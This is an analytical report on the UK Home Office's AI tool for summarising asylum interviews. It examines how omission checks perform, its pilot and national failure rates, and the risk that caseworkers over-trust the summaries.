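The rates changed when the researchers applied the checks to 261 notes from the commercial products in their census. The fact-by-fact check flagged 52 per cent of the notes with a known omission and 22 per cent of those in which the census had found no error. For the single-prompt check, the figures were 85 and 44 per cent. Some of the flags on notes with no known error may have been correct, because the census could have missed omissions. Even so, a threshold that works on test notes may not work on real ones. After the researchers reset the single-prompt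 check's threshold for these notes, it caught 32 per cent of those with a known omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An asylum department would need to reset the threshold using its own transcripts and summaries.

Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results. They did the work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the fact-by-fact check themselves. The doctor who reviewed ten disagreements between that check and an ordinary judge, and preferred the check's verdict in all ten, is a co-author. However, they published their test notes and instructions, reported that a judge from their own product was close to chance on omissions, and acknowledged that their best method misses most omissions. An independent test on asylum interviews would be stronger evidence.

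A tester can catch more omissions by asking people to read more. Bedi and colleagues developed CARE, a system that scores each source sentence for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out. It then shows the highest-scoring sentences to a reviewer. On five sets of medical and scientific documents, it found about 90 per cent of the omissions on a list made by GPT-5, which served as the standard for the test. The reviewer had to read 29 per cent of the source sentences for doctor–patient conversations, and between 62 and 72 per cent for the three sets of longer documents with much shorter summaries. A fifty-page asylum transcript resembles those longer documents, so catching nearly every omission might require someone to read most of it.

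A tester can also change a fact in the source and check whether the model then assigns the summary a lower probability. If a transcript says that four men came and the tester changes this to seven, the probability of a summary that mentions four men should fall more than that of a summary that omits the number. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries with four small models. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at telling summaries with an omission from complete ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The scores fell to about 0.6 after they corrected for the effect of merely rewording the source. Someone also has to name the fact in advance, so the method cannot replace the list.

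### What the detection rates mean in practice

Suppose a department produces 10,000 summaries, of which 2,000 have a serious omission. If the checks performed as they did on the test notes, the results would be:

| Check | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms | Unflagged summaries that have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact | 492 | 1,508 | 216 | 16% |
| Single prompt | 738 | 1,262 | 496 | 14% |

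A flag is useful because it is right 69 per cent of the time with the fact-by-fact check and 60 per cent with the single-prompt check. The absence of a flag is much less informative. It lowers the chance of a serious omission only from 20 per cent to 16 or 14 per cent, depending on the check, so a caseworker should not treat an unflagged summary as safe.

The table uses the detection rates for omissions of all grades. Of the omissions that the researchers graded critical, the fact-by-fact check caught 39.7 per cent and the single-prompt check caught 58.9 per cent. If all 2,000 omissions were critical, the fact-by-fact check would catch about 794 and the single-prompt check about 1,178.

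The share of summaries that a check flags is also a poor estimate of the share with an omission. In this example, the fact-by-fact check flags 708 summaries, or 7.1 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct this if the judge's own error rates are known:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

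Here that gives (7.1 − 2.7)/(24.6 − 2.7), or 20 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which Fox and colleagues estimated from only 112 good notes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 7.6 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the same number of flags would mean that only 11 per cent of summaries had an omission.

Testers therefore need a set of summaries that both people and the model judge have checked. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 of these are needed to make the confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited model judgements. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises anyone who publishes such a rate to include the size of this set and the judge's error rates. It also warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on different models' output. A department that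 changes its summariser should therefore measure the judge's accuracy again.

### How many summaries to check

The failure rate found in a random sample is an estimate. If 10 of 200 summaries have a severe error, the observed rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. An interval calculated in this way will contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. If 100 of 2,000 summaries had a severe error, the interval would run from 4.1 to 6.0 per cent, which is roughly a third as wide for ten times as many summaries checked.

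A department that checks 200 summaries and finds no severe errors could still have them in 150 of every 10,000 summaries. If the true rate were 1.5 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 200 checks. By the rule of three, after *n* checks with no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To bring this limit down to one in 1,000, the department would need about 3,000 checks with no severe errors.

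These calculations assume that the checkers find every severe error. If they find only half, 200 clean checks are compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. Testers can measure the share that checkers find by planting known errors among the summaries. Planting an error by removing a fact takes care, because summaries repeat facts. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from medical notes, 44 per cent of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

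### Which summaries to check

A summariser can work badly for one group of applicants even when its average error rate is low. Suppose 5 per cent of interviews are in one language, and severe errors occur in 30 per cent of their summaries but in only 3 per cent of the others. The overall rate would be just over 4 per cent. A random sample of 200 would include about ten interviews in that language, and even if checks found no severe errors in those ten summaries, the true rate for that language could still be about 26 per cent.

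Testers can avoid this by stratifying, which means drawing a separate random sample from each group. To calculate the overall rate, they should weight each group's results by its size. Language is an obvious way to group asylum interviews, because interpreting from different languages may leave different kinds of unclear English in the transcripts.

The model judge's accuracy may also vary by language. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell faithful news summaries from unfaithful ones. With a simple instruction, one model scored 78 per cent in Spanish but only 55 per cent in Amharic, where guessing would score 50. The best method raised these scores to 86 and 65 per cent. These results are a reason to measure a judge's accuracy separately for each language. They do not predict its accuracy on interpreted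 interviews, because the articles and summaries were in the languages tested, while asylum transcripts are in English.

Testers should also sample each main type of claim separately, because different details matter in, for example, a political claim and one based on sexuality. Interviews about trauma should have their own sample because they may contain more gaps, corrections and late disclosures. Testers could identify some of these interviews from medical reports or the interviewer's notes about distress, but would miss applicants whose trauma nobody had recorded.

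If testers divide the sample into 20 groups and compare them, one may look unusually bad by chance. They should choose the main groups in advance and check a surprising result with a fresh sample. Automatic checks also need care with subgroups. Bedi and colleagues note that CARE's statistical guarantee applies to documents on average, not to each subgroup.

### A fair comparison with people

A perfect summary is the right standard for counting errors, but the choice between a model and a person depends on how many errors each makes. As described earlier, all 98 clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues audited differed materially from their transcripts. About a third of the discrepancies in the British notes were critical, although the auditor was a language model that applied a strict standard.

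Police interviews provide closer evidence. *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 handwritten witness statements from real British cases with transcripts of the interviews. Officers had written the statements, and the witnesses had signed them as accurate. Every statement contained errors, and 13 included details that the witness had never mentioned. In the worst case, omissions made up 52 per cent of the details the researchers coded.

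Some of the changes affected what the witness could have known. One witness said they "couldn't hear what was being said", but in the statement they recalled the conversation. Another statement left out "I didn't actually see any damage", and one added that nothing had obstructed the witness's view. A summariser that made these changes to an asylum interview would fail the checks for hedges and additions.

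A second person coded four of the 15 statements, and Milne and colleagues report 99.3 per cent agreement. That figure compares the number of details in each category, so two coders could reach the same count while choosing different details. A test of asylum summaries should compare the coders' judgements fact by fact. The officers also had to interview the witness and write the statement in the same session, which is harder than summarising a finished transcript.

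For a fair comparison, caseworkers and the model should summarise the same transcripts for the same purpose and to the same length. The caseworkers should have as much time as on a normal working day. Graders should then check every summary against the same list of facts, without knowing who or what wrote it. They should compare the types of error as well as the totals, because an error that one caseworker makes habitually, such as dropping "I think", affects only that caseworker's cases, but the same error in a model can affect every applicant whose interview it summarises.

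## The Home Office tool, from pilot to national use

The Home Office developed ACS to save its caseworkers reading time. It had a backlog of around 100,000 asylum cases in late 2024, while it was piloting the tool, according to a WIRED article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Caseworkers had to read a long transcript for each claim, and often had to refresh their memory of it later. A short summary could remind them what the claim was about before they turned to the full record.

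The government also hoped that faster decisions would shorten delays, reduce spending on accommodation and speed up deportations, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, which reports on immigration law. Applicants with a good claim would get protection sooner. Ministers describe ACS as an aid, and caseworkers must still read all the evidence. If they do, some errors in the summary may cause no harm.

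The public evidence on how well ACS works comes mainly from a 2024 pilot and figures that campaigners obtained from the department in 2026.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of ACS in the same two decision-making units.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June 2024 | September to October 2024 |
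| Caseworkers using ACS | 60 | 45 |
| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15 | 15 |
| ACS users who answered the survey | 26 | 6 |

The department asked everyone to log each case they worked on. Over the two phases they logged 334 cases with ACS and 95 without it, or about three per person per phase in both groups. Evaluators also interviewed 11 users after the second phase.

Caseworkers with ACS reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average than those without it, a saving of 32 per cent. These figures imply that the comparison group took about 72 minutes and the ACS group about 49.

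On the day the evaluation came out, the asylum minister Angela Eagle told LBC radio that the government could cut "by nearly a third" the time "it takes for cases to be summarised" (quoted in Byline Times' *Outside the system*, 2025). But the pilot measured the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, which is only one part of their work on a claim, so the share of time saved on the whole case must be smaller.

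The 23-minute saving is also uncertain because the comparison group had only 15 people at a time. If two of them had each taken an hour longer per case, the group's average would have risen by eight minutes, about a third of the reported saving. The Home Office gives no margin of error and does not explain how it chose who would use ACS. In the APS pilot, it checked that both groups had handled similar nationalities and types of claim before attributing the time saving to the tool, but it reports no such check for ACS. It also acknowledges that all its methods relied on self-reporting and that it picked the two units because they were available rather than typical.

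The figure also excludes the time of the technical specialists who checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. The department may have saved caseworkers 23 minutes but used some of that time on these checks.

### What the caseworkers stopped reading

Ministers say that ACS saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out a tension between these claims. Because the minutes saved had been spent reviewing transcripts, he argues that ACS saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

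The summaries could have saved time even if caseworkers read the whole transcript. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and a caseworker returning to a case after several weeks may be able to use the summary instead of rereading the transcript. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Some of them may also have skipped pages, but the evaluation does not report how much of the transcript anyone read, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. If most of the saving came from skipped pages, it would depend on caseworkers breaking the rule that is supposed to make the tool safe.

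The Home Office could find out fairly easily by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long, with and without a summary, or by asking them afterwards about details that appear only in the transcript.

### The summaries that specialists removed

The specialists judged 9 per cent of the summaries to be inaccurate or incomplete. They removed these from the pilot, and caseworkers handled those cases without ACS.

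The Home Office does not publish the number of summaries behind the 9 per cent figure. If the 334 logged cases were the ones that kept their summaries, the specialists removed about 33 out of 367. The Home Office also does not explain how much had to be missing before a specialist rejected a summary, or whether the specialists listed the material facts before reading it. The medical audits showed that reviewers' instructions can change an error rate several-fold. The 9 per cent is best understood as the share of summaries that these specialists considered too poor to use. Some of the other 91 per cent may have had errors that the specialists missed or tolerated.

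Removing the bad summaries before caseworkers saw them was right in a trial on real asylum claims. But it means that all the pilot's other results, including the time saving, the users' opinions and the quality of the decisions, describe ACS with a human check on each summary.

### Decision quality

To find out whether ACS affected decisions, reviewers checked some decisions from each group and recorded whether they "sustained" each one, which appears to mean that it passed the review. The proportion sustained was similar in both groups, and none of the reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool.

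The Home Office does not give the number of decisions reviewed or the proportions sustained. If the reviewers had looked at 30 decisions from each group and sustained 80 per cent in both, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 20 percentage points either way, so ACS could have made decisions much worse without the review detecting it. If they had reviewed all 429 logged cases, the interval would still extend about nine points either way. The pilot was therefore too small to rule out a harmful effect on decisions, however many of its cases were reviewed.

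The evaluation's executive summary says the tools "did not appear" to affect quality, but its conclusion drops the hedge and says ACS "did not impact on decision quality". The evidence supports only the first version.

Reviewers may also have been unable to trace a bad decision to a bad summary. If a decision ignores the applicant's explanation for an inconsistency, a reviewer who has not read the summary cannot tell whether the caseworker missed the explanation in the transcript or never looked for it because the summary left it out. The evaluation does not mention whether the reviewers had the summaries.

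Outsiders cannot yet fill this gap with the department's regular statistics. In a February 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said the Home Office had delayed publishing its decision-quality data for 2024/25 while it reviewed the methodology and thresholds.

The evaluators interviewed 11 users about whether they relied too much on ACS. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so, but people are not always aware of what influences them. The users' view also fits poorly with the government's statement, in another answer in Parallel Parliament, that AI will give decision-makers "insightful information that further informs outcomes". If summaries inform outcomes, errors in them can affect those outcomes too.

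The pilot was also too small to test whether ACS worked worse for some applicants than others. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the Home Office accepts that it could not fully test other characteristics and would need to keep monitoring them.

### The 23 per cent who were not fully confident

One of the most widely quoted results is that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, present it as a share of caseworkers, and a minister repeated it in a parliamentary answer, available on Parallel Parliament.

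The 23 per cent figure probably represents six of the 26 users who answered the survey after the first phase. The Home Office excluded replies from the survey after the second phase because only six users answered it. The other survey results for ACS also correspond to whole numbers out of 26: 20 people said the summary helped them understand the case quickly (77 per cent), 17 would continue to use it (65 per cent) and 11 thought it gave the right amount of information (42 per cent).

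Because only 26 of the 60 people who could have replied did so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 23 per cent figure is wide, from about 11 to 42 per cent. The interval also assumes that those 26 were typical of the 60, but people who liked the tool or were annoyed by it may have been more likely to reply.

The figure is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument. It also measures confidence rather than accuracy. Twenty of the 26 apparently reported no lack of confidence, but they could have been wrong, particularly about omissions. The 42 per cent may be more useful to the developers, since it means that more than half of those who replied did not think they were getting the right amount of information. The published figure does not show whether they wanted more or less.

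### No references to the transcript

In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The Home Office says the designers left these references out to keep the tool technically simpler, and that it could reconsider this later. Some users said the summaries saved little time without references.

References would help most with hardening. A caseworker who read "five police officers" and saw a reference to questions 3 and 4 could find "maybe four or five" and "my neighbour told me" in seconds. Without the reference, they would have to search the whole transcript or trust the summary. References would help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no reference.

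Another British agency has shown that such references are feasible. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a tool at the Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. The tool summarises the evidence in about 1,200 referrals a month and cites the source document for each point. The agency has listed the tool in the government's public register of algorithms, where ACS does not appear, but has not published an accuracy figure.

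It is unclear whether the national version of ACS gives references, which matters for the department's current defence of the tool. Bot Mutiny reports that a spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that caseworkers use AI only "to assist in navigating interview records and policy information". A summary would do that if it gave question numbers, but without them it gives the reader an account of the interview and little help in finding anything in it.

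### From two units to every caseworker

The evaluation recommended that the Home Office deal with the tool's limitations before a full roll-out, monitor its accuracy continuously in the early stages, and evaluate it fully after deployment. The department gave all caseworkers APS in July 2025 and ACS in April 2026.

Most of what is known about ACS since then comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. Over six months, the digital rights group sought information through 11 parliamentary questions, tabled by two MPs, and ten freedom of information requests. Illingworth reports that the Home Office refused five of the requests because answering them would cost too much. Open Rights Group wants the government to suspend both tools, so its interpretations need careful checking, but the central figures come from the Home Office itself.

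Between April and July, subject matter experts inside the department checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, leaving 19 with neither result. Summaries that failed, or that someone had flagged, went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

If all 45 failures had a second review, the other 11 summaries reviewed must have been flagged ones. These might be among the missing 19, but we cannot tell from the published numbers. The failure rate depends on how the missing summaries and the second review are counted.

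| Way of counting | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First review, treating the missing 19 as not failed | 45 of 203 | 22% |
| First review, leaving out the missing 19 | 45 of 184 | 24% |
| First review, treating the missing 19 as failed | 64 of 203 | 32% |
| Only summaries that failed the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% |

The first of these figures is quoted most often. If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 17 to 28 per cent. If they chose mainly difficult cases, or cases from one office, the rate for all summaries could be quite different.

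The way summaries were chosen for a second review seems to push the 15 per cent figure down. It counts only failures that a second reviewer confirmed, which may make it seem the fairer figure, but summaries that passed the first review apparently did not get a second unless someone had flagged them. The second review could therefore overturn many mistaken fails but few mistaken passes.

The second reviewer often reached a different result. Of the 56 summaries, 26 did not fail the second time. If the 56 included all 45 that failed the first review, only 11 had been flagged without failing, so at least 15 failures were reversed. Either the first reviewers were too strict, the second were too lenient, or the standard is vague enough for two experts to apply it differently. The Open Rights Group says it is unclear exactly how the experts decide that a summary fails, according to Electronic Immigration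 Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

### What counts as a failure

The Home Office explained part of the standard in September 2026, in a freedom of information response that Illingworth quotes. A summary fails if the experts consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, which concerns factual accuracy. Relevance, another of the marking form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low relevance score does not by itself make a summary fail.

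A very bad omission could still count against a summary indirectly, but smaller ones might not. If a summary described the applicant's schooling and left out the persecution, an expert would presumably call it useless for orientation. But the fluent summary of the invented interview, which kept fewer than half of the material facts, would still give a caseworker a good idea of what the claim was about. An expert might mark it down for "five police officers", but if that one phrase were corrected, the summary could pass with all its omissions.

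The rule is defensible if ACS is only for orientation, since an overview has to leave things out. But even an overview should contain the most important facts, which are exactly what the relevance criterion covers, so it is hard to see why a summary without them should pass.

This also limits what readers can learn from the 22 per cent figure. Under the marking rule, the failure rate could stay the same while omissions became more common, or fall because the model wrote less and so made fewer false statements. The Home Office already has the relevance scores for the summaries it has checked. It could publish them with almost no effort, and readers would learn more about ACS from them than from another overall pass rate.

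### Why 9 per cent and 22 per cent are not comparable

The Open Rights Group describes the failure rates in national use as "significantly higher" than the 9 per cent found in the pilot. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the two checks differed in several ways.

| | Pilot, 2024 | National use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Technical specialists | Subject matter experts |
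| What they checked | Every summary in the pilot | A sample of 203 |
| Reasons for rejecting a summary | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Where the cases came from | Two units | Potentially all units |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at first review |

Experts in asylum casework may notice mistakes that technical specialists would miss, such as a wrong account of why someone fears the police. This would raise the later figure even if ACS had not changed. The marking rules may have lowered it, since missing information was a reason to reject a summary in the pilot but is no longer a separate one. The transcripts may also have been harder to summarise, or the developers may have changed the instructions given to the model.

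So the figures do not establish that ACS got worse. To test that, the department would have to give the same graders a mix of summaries from 2024 and 2026 without telling them which year each came from.

In the pilot, specialists removed the rejected summaries before caseworkers could read them, but in national use nobody checks every summary first. If the 22 per cent figure is about right, the department's experts would fail roughly one in five of the summaries caseworkers have been receiving.

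### How many summaries the department checks

The Open Rights Group also reports that the experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced, and the percentage is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases. Illingworth shows that this is about four months of cases at an average of 17,515 a month.

This estimate is rough because a case that the Home Office handles in a given month does not necessarily produce a new interview summary, and because four months is probably too long. On 20 April the minister Mike Tapp described the full roll-out as "due April 2026", in an answer on Parallel Parliament. If national use began only after that, it had lasted at most about three and a third months by the end of July. At the same monthly rate, this gives about 58,000 cases, and the share checked becomes 0.35 per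 cent. If ACS had produced only 20,000 summaries, the share would be 1 per cent.

Sampling a low share of the summaries is not a serious fault in itself, because a random sample of 203 gives nearly the same margin of error whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. But a sample this size can still miss a severe problem in one group, such as speakers of a particular language.

The department could check many more summaries and still save time. Suppose checking one summary against its transcript takes 72 minutes, as long as the pilot's comparison group spent reviewing a transcript. Checking one summary in 20 would take an average of 3.6 minutes per case, out of the 23 saved. The saving would disappear only if the department checked about a third of all summaries.

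Caseworkers can also report a bad summary to a feedback inbox. Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. If ACS produced even 10,000 summaries in that time and 22 per cent were bad enough to fail, caseworkers could have reported about 2,200. The small number of reports is no evidence that the summaries are good, because caseworkers may not have noticed the errors, may have corrected for them without telling anyone, or may have been too busy to report them.

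The department's ordinary quality checks do not cover the summaries either. Norris wrote to one of the MPs in June that monthly checks examine whether caseworkers have considered all the evidence. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that these checks do not include the AI summary. Alsherif and Deen add that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original material. A caseworker could therefore read both the summary and the transcript and follow every rule without comparing the two.

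### The unpublished prompt

The Home Office has refused to publish the ACS prompt, the written instructions that tell the model what to include in the summary and how to write it. The wording could matter a great deal. In the study of clinical documents described earlier, a few extra lines of instruction made the models noticeably less likely to turn hedged statements into definite ones. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the ACS prompt has similar lines, or whether it instructs the model to include the interviewer's questions, the applicant's corrections and differences from the screening interview.

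Applicants who knew the prompt might try to exploit it, for instance by using phrases the model is instructed to look for. This would be difficult because they testify orally, through an interpreter and in answer to someone else's questions. An instruction to preserve doubt and report both versions of a contradiction would be hard to exploit at all.

Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to get round the refusal by reconstructing the prompt. He took the part of the applicant in an interview and ran the reconstructed prompt 100 times to see how the summary changed. The same transcript can produce a different summary each time, so one might keep "I think" and the next might drop it. A caseworker normally sees only one summary and cannot know what another run would have included.

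This informal test can illustrate how unstable such summaries may be, but it cannot provide an error rate for ACS, because he guessed at the prompt and used a single invented interview, which cannot represent the range of real claims. The Home Office could repeat the test with its actual prompt and a set of past transcripts, and count how often each material fact appears in the summaries. A fact that appears in 60 of 100 summaries would be missing for many applicants by chance alone.

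### Whether decisions have become faster

Ministers justify ACS by its effect on productivity. The Open Rights Group looked for that effect in the national figures and found the opposite of what ministers had promised. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the mean time from substantive interview to decision was 29 per cent longer.

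These figures do not show that ACS slowed casework. A department makes fewer decisions if it has fewer cases ready to decide, and the average waiting time can rise when caseworkers reach the oldest cases. Staff turnover could also easily outweigh a saving of 23 minutes per case. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that an inspection of asylum casework found that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job.

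For the same reason, the government cannot credit ACS with the reduction in the backlog. The number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June 2026, according to WIRED, but ACS was in national use for little more than the last two months of that year.

The pilot did not establish that the tool saves money. The Home Office said that working this out would require a larger sample, the cost of full deployment and a better understanding of the changes needed across the asylum system. The calculation should also include the cost of wrong decisions. If summaries caused even a small number of extra appeals, the work on those appeals could use up much of the time the tool saves.

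### What may change next

The Home Office says that it monitors the tools regularly. In answers published on Parallel Parliament, a minister said that the Home Office had agreed its evaluation methods with the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government policy, and that follow-up evaluations would come "in due course". In October 2026 the Home Office told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the roll-out, but Bot Mutiny's account gives no date for them. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because it considers the tools to be "still in early deployment and iteration", although every caseworker already has them.

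An outside inspection is possible. WIRED reported that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office's work in this area, had asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspector's office would not confirm which topics it was considering, but referred to its 2025 finding that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools "were varied". Only APS was in national use that year, so the finding may not have been about ACS. An inspector could ask for material that campaigners have failed to obtain, above all the prompt, the completed marking forms and the method for choosing which summaries to check.

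The model behind ACS may soon change. No published government document names it. The Open Rights Group identifies it as GPT-4o, while WIRED calls it GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If this affects ACS, the Home Office will have to switch models within weeks. A newer model may well make fewer errors, but the 9 per cent and 22 per cent figures would not apply to it, and the department would need to test the summaries again before caseworkers used them.

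## Whether the decision-maker will catch the errors

Ministers mainly answer concerns about ACS by saying that a trained official reads all the evidence before deciding the claim. Reading the evidence corrects a faulty summary only if the caseworker notices that an answer in the transcript differs from the summary, and then relies on the transcript. The Home Office's evaluation did not test whether caseworkers notice such differences. The available evidence comes mostly from experiments on other people who check or use text written by software.

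### Faster reading or less reading

The 23 minutes that pilot users saved could reflect faster reading or skipped pages. If a transcript has 50 pages, the comparison group's 72 minutes come to about 1.4 minutes a page. In 49 minutes, a caseworker with ACS could read all 50 pages nearly one and a half times as fast, or read 34 pages at the comparison group's speed and skip 16.

Page-by-page timings would help to show whether the summary makes reading easier or leads caseworkers to skip pages. Easier reading should slightly reduce the time spent on every page, while skipping will leave some pages with almost no time and others with as much as before. But a caseworker can have a page open and still miss a "maybe" in the middle of it, so the department would also need to test what caseworkers notice.

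It could ask caseworkers to decide closed cases as an exercise, giving some a correct summary, some a summary with one planted error, and some only the transcript. If caseworkers with the faulty summary repeated the error in their reasons, the timings would show whether they had skipped the page or read it without noticing. Forty caseworkers each deciding five cases from faulty summaries would have 200 chances to miss an error. If they missed half, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 43 to 57 per cent, or somewhat wider because each caseworker's results tend to be alike.

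Some caseworkers can also draw on their own memory of the interview. In July 2025, 252 decision-makers answered a survey published in *An inspection of asylum casework* by the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (Tuckett, 2026). Seventy-three per cent said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, which appears to mean that the interviewer also decides the claim. A caseworker who decides the next day may remember that the applicant said "maybe four or five". After several weeks, they may have forgotten such details and need the summary to supply them.

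### How many errors people catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would correct mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply that they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

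The experiment was small, and because every doctor had drafts, it cannot show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves. Caseworkers could be more or less likely than the doctors to catch errors. They spend much longer on a claim than a doctor spends on a message, which gives them more chances to notice a mistake. But the doctors were responsible for the replies, which they had to send under their own names, while nobody asks a caseworker to correct the summary.

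Other medical evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Doctors checking their own notes probably remember what they said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. A decision-maker checking a fluent summary of an interview that someone else conducted has neither of these advantages.

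The review also warns that people may find omissions especially hard to spot. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's experiment did not, but that experiment used only four faulty drafts, too few to settle the question.

People also differ in how much they check. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI to draft their notes. Of these, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Some of those who corrected little may have had better software. But if caseworkers vary as much in how carefully they check, an applicant's protection against a bad summary will depend on which caseworker gets the file.

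As a rough calculation, suppose 22 in every 100 summaries are bad enough to fail, as in the department's first review. If caseworkers missed as many of these as Biro's doctors missed faulty drafts, about 15 of the 100 claims would go ahead with the problem unnoticed. If they did as well as the people reviewing speech-recognition notes, about three would. Neither figure is a forecast for ACS, but caseworkers could be a fairly good safeguard or quite a poor one, and the Home Office has not measured which.

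### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Checking one phrase of an ACS summary takes a lot of effort if the caseworker has to search a fifty-page transcript for it.

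No recent experiment appears to have tested automation bias in officials who decide asylum claims, and results from the general public may exaggerate the risk. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in the other experiments had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

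Like the experts, caseworkers know the work and make decisions with real consequences, but their incentives are more mixed. In Tuckett's survey, 84 per cent said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2 per cent said quality, and 11 per cent said both. The department raised its productivity targets that July, and 86 per cent of respondents disagreed that the targets were at the right level. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, has described individual performance targets as a way to keep standards high, but the survey suggests that few caseworkers agree.

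*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people were particularly likely to skip independent checks of automated advice under heavy mental load. The Home Office describes the load on decision-makers as high and designed ACS partly to reduce it. A good summary could leave a caseworker with more attention for the difficult passages, but that benefit will disappear if managers respond to the time saved by raising targets again.

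Caseworkers also get little chance to learn when they have trusted a summary too much. Tuckett found that the department had been unable to send data on asylum appeal outcomes to decision-making units since a change of computer system, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Without this feedback, a caseworker may never find out that a judge overturned their refusal, and so have no reason to read the next summary more sceptically.

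### First impressions

A summary can influence its reader without containing a false statement. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four older models summarise 1,000 American news interviews. Another model classified the tone of each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Between 22 and 26 per cent of the summaries differed in tone from the interview, most often changing from negative to neutral. The same change in an asylum summary might make an account of persecution seem less serious, even if the summary included every event.

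Alessa and colleagues assume that changes in tone affect readers, but they did not test this. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how AI summaries affect people's judgements of Amazon products. They showed 278 American adults descriptions of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers also reversed the tone of some summaries, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow".

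People anchored on whichever source they read first. The AI summary influenced them more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Only the reviews could displace an impression people had already formed. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

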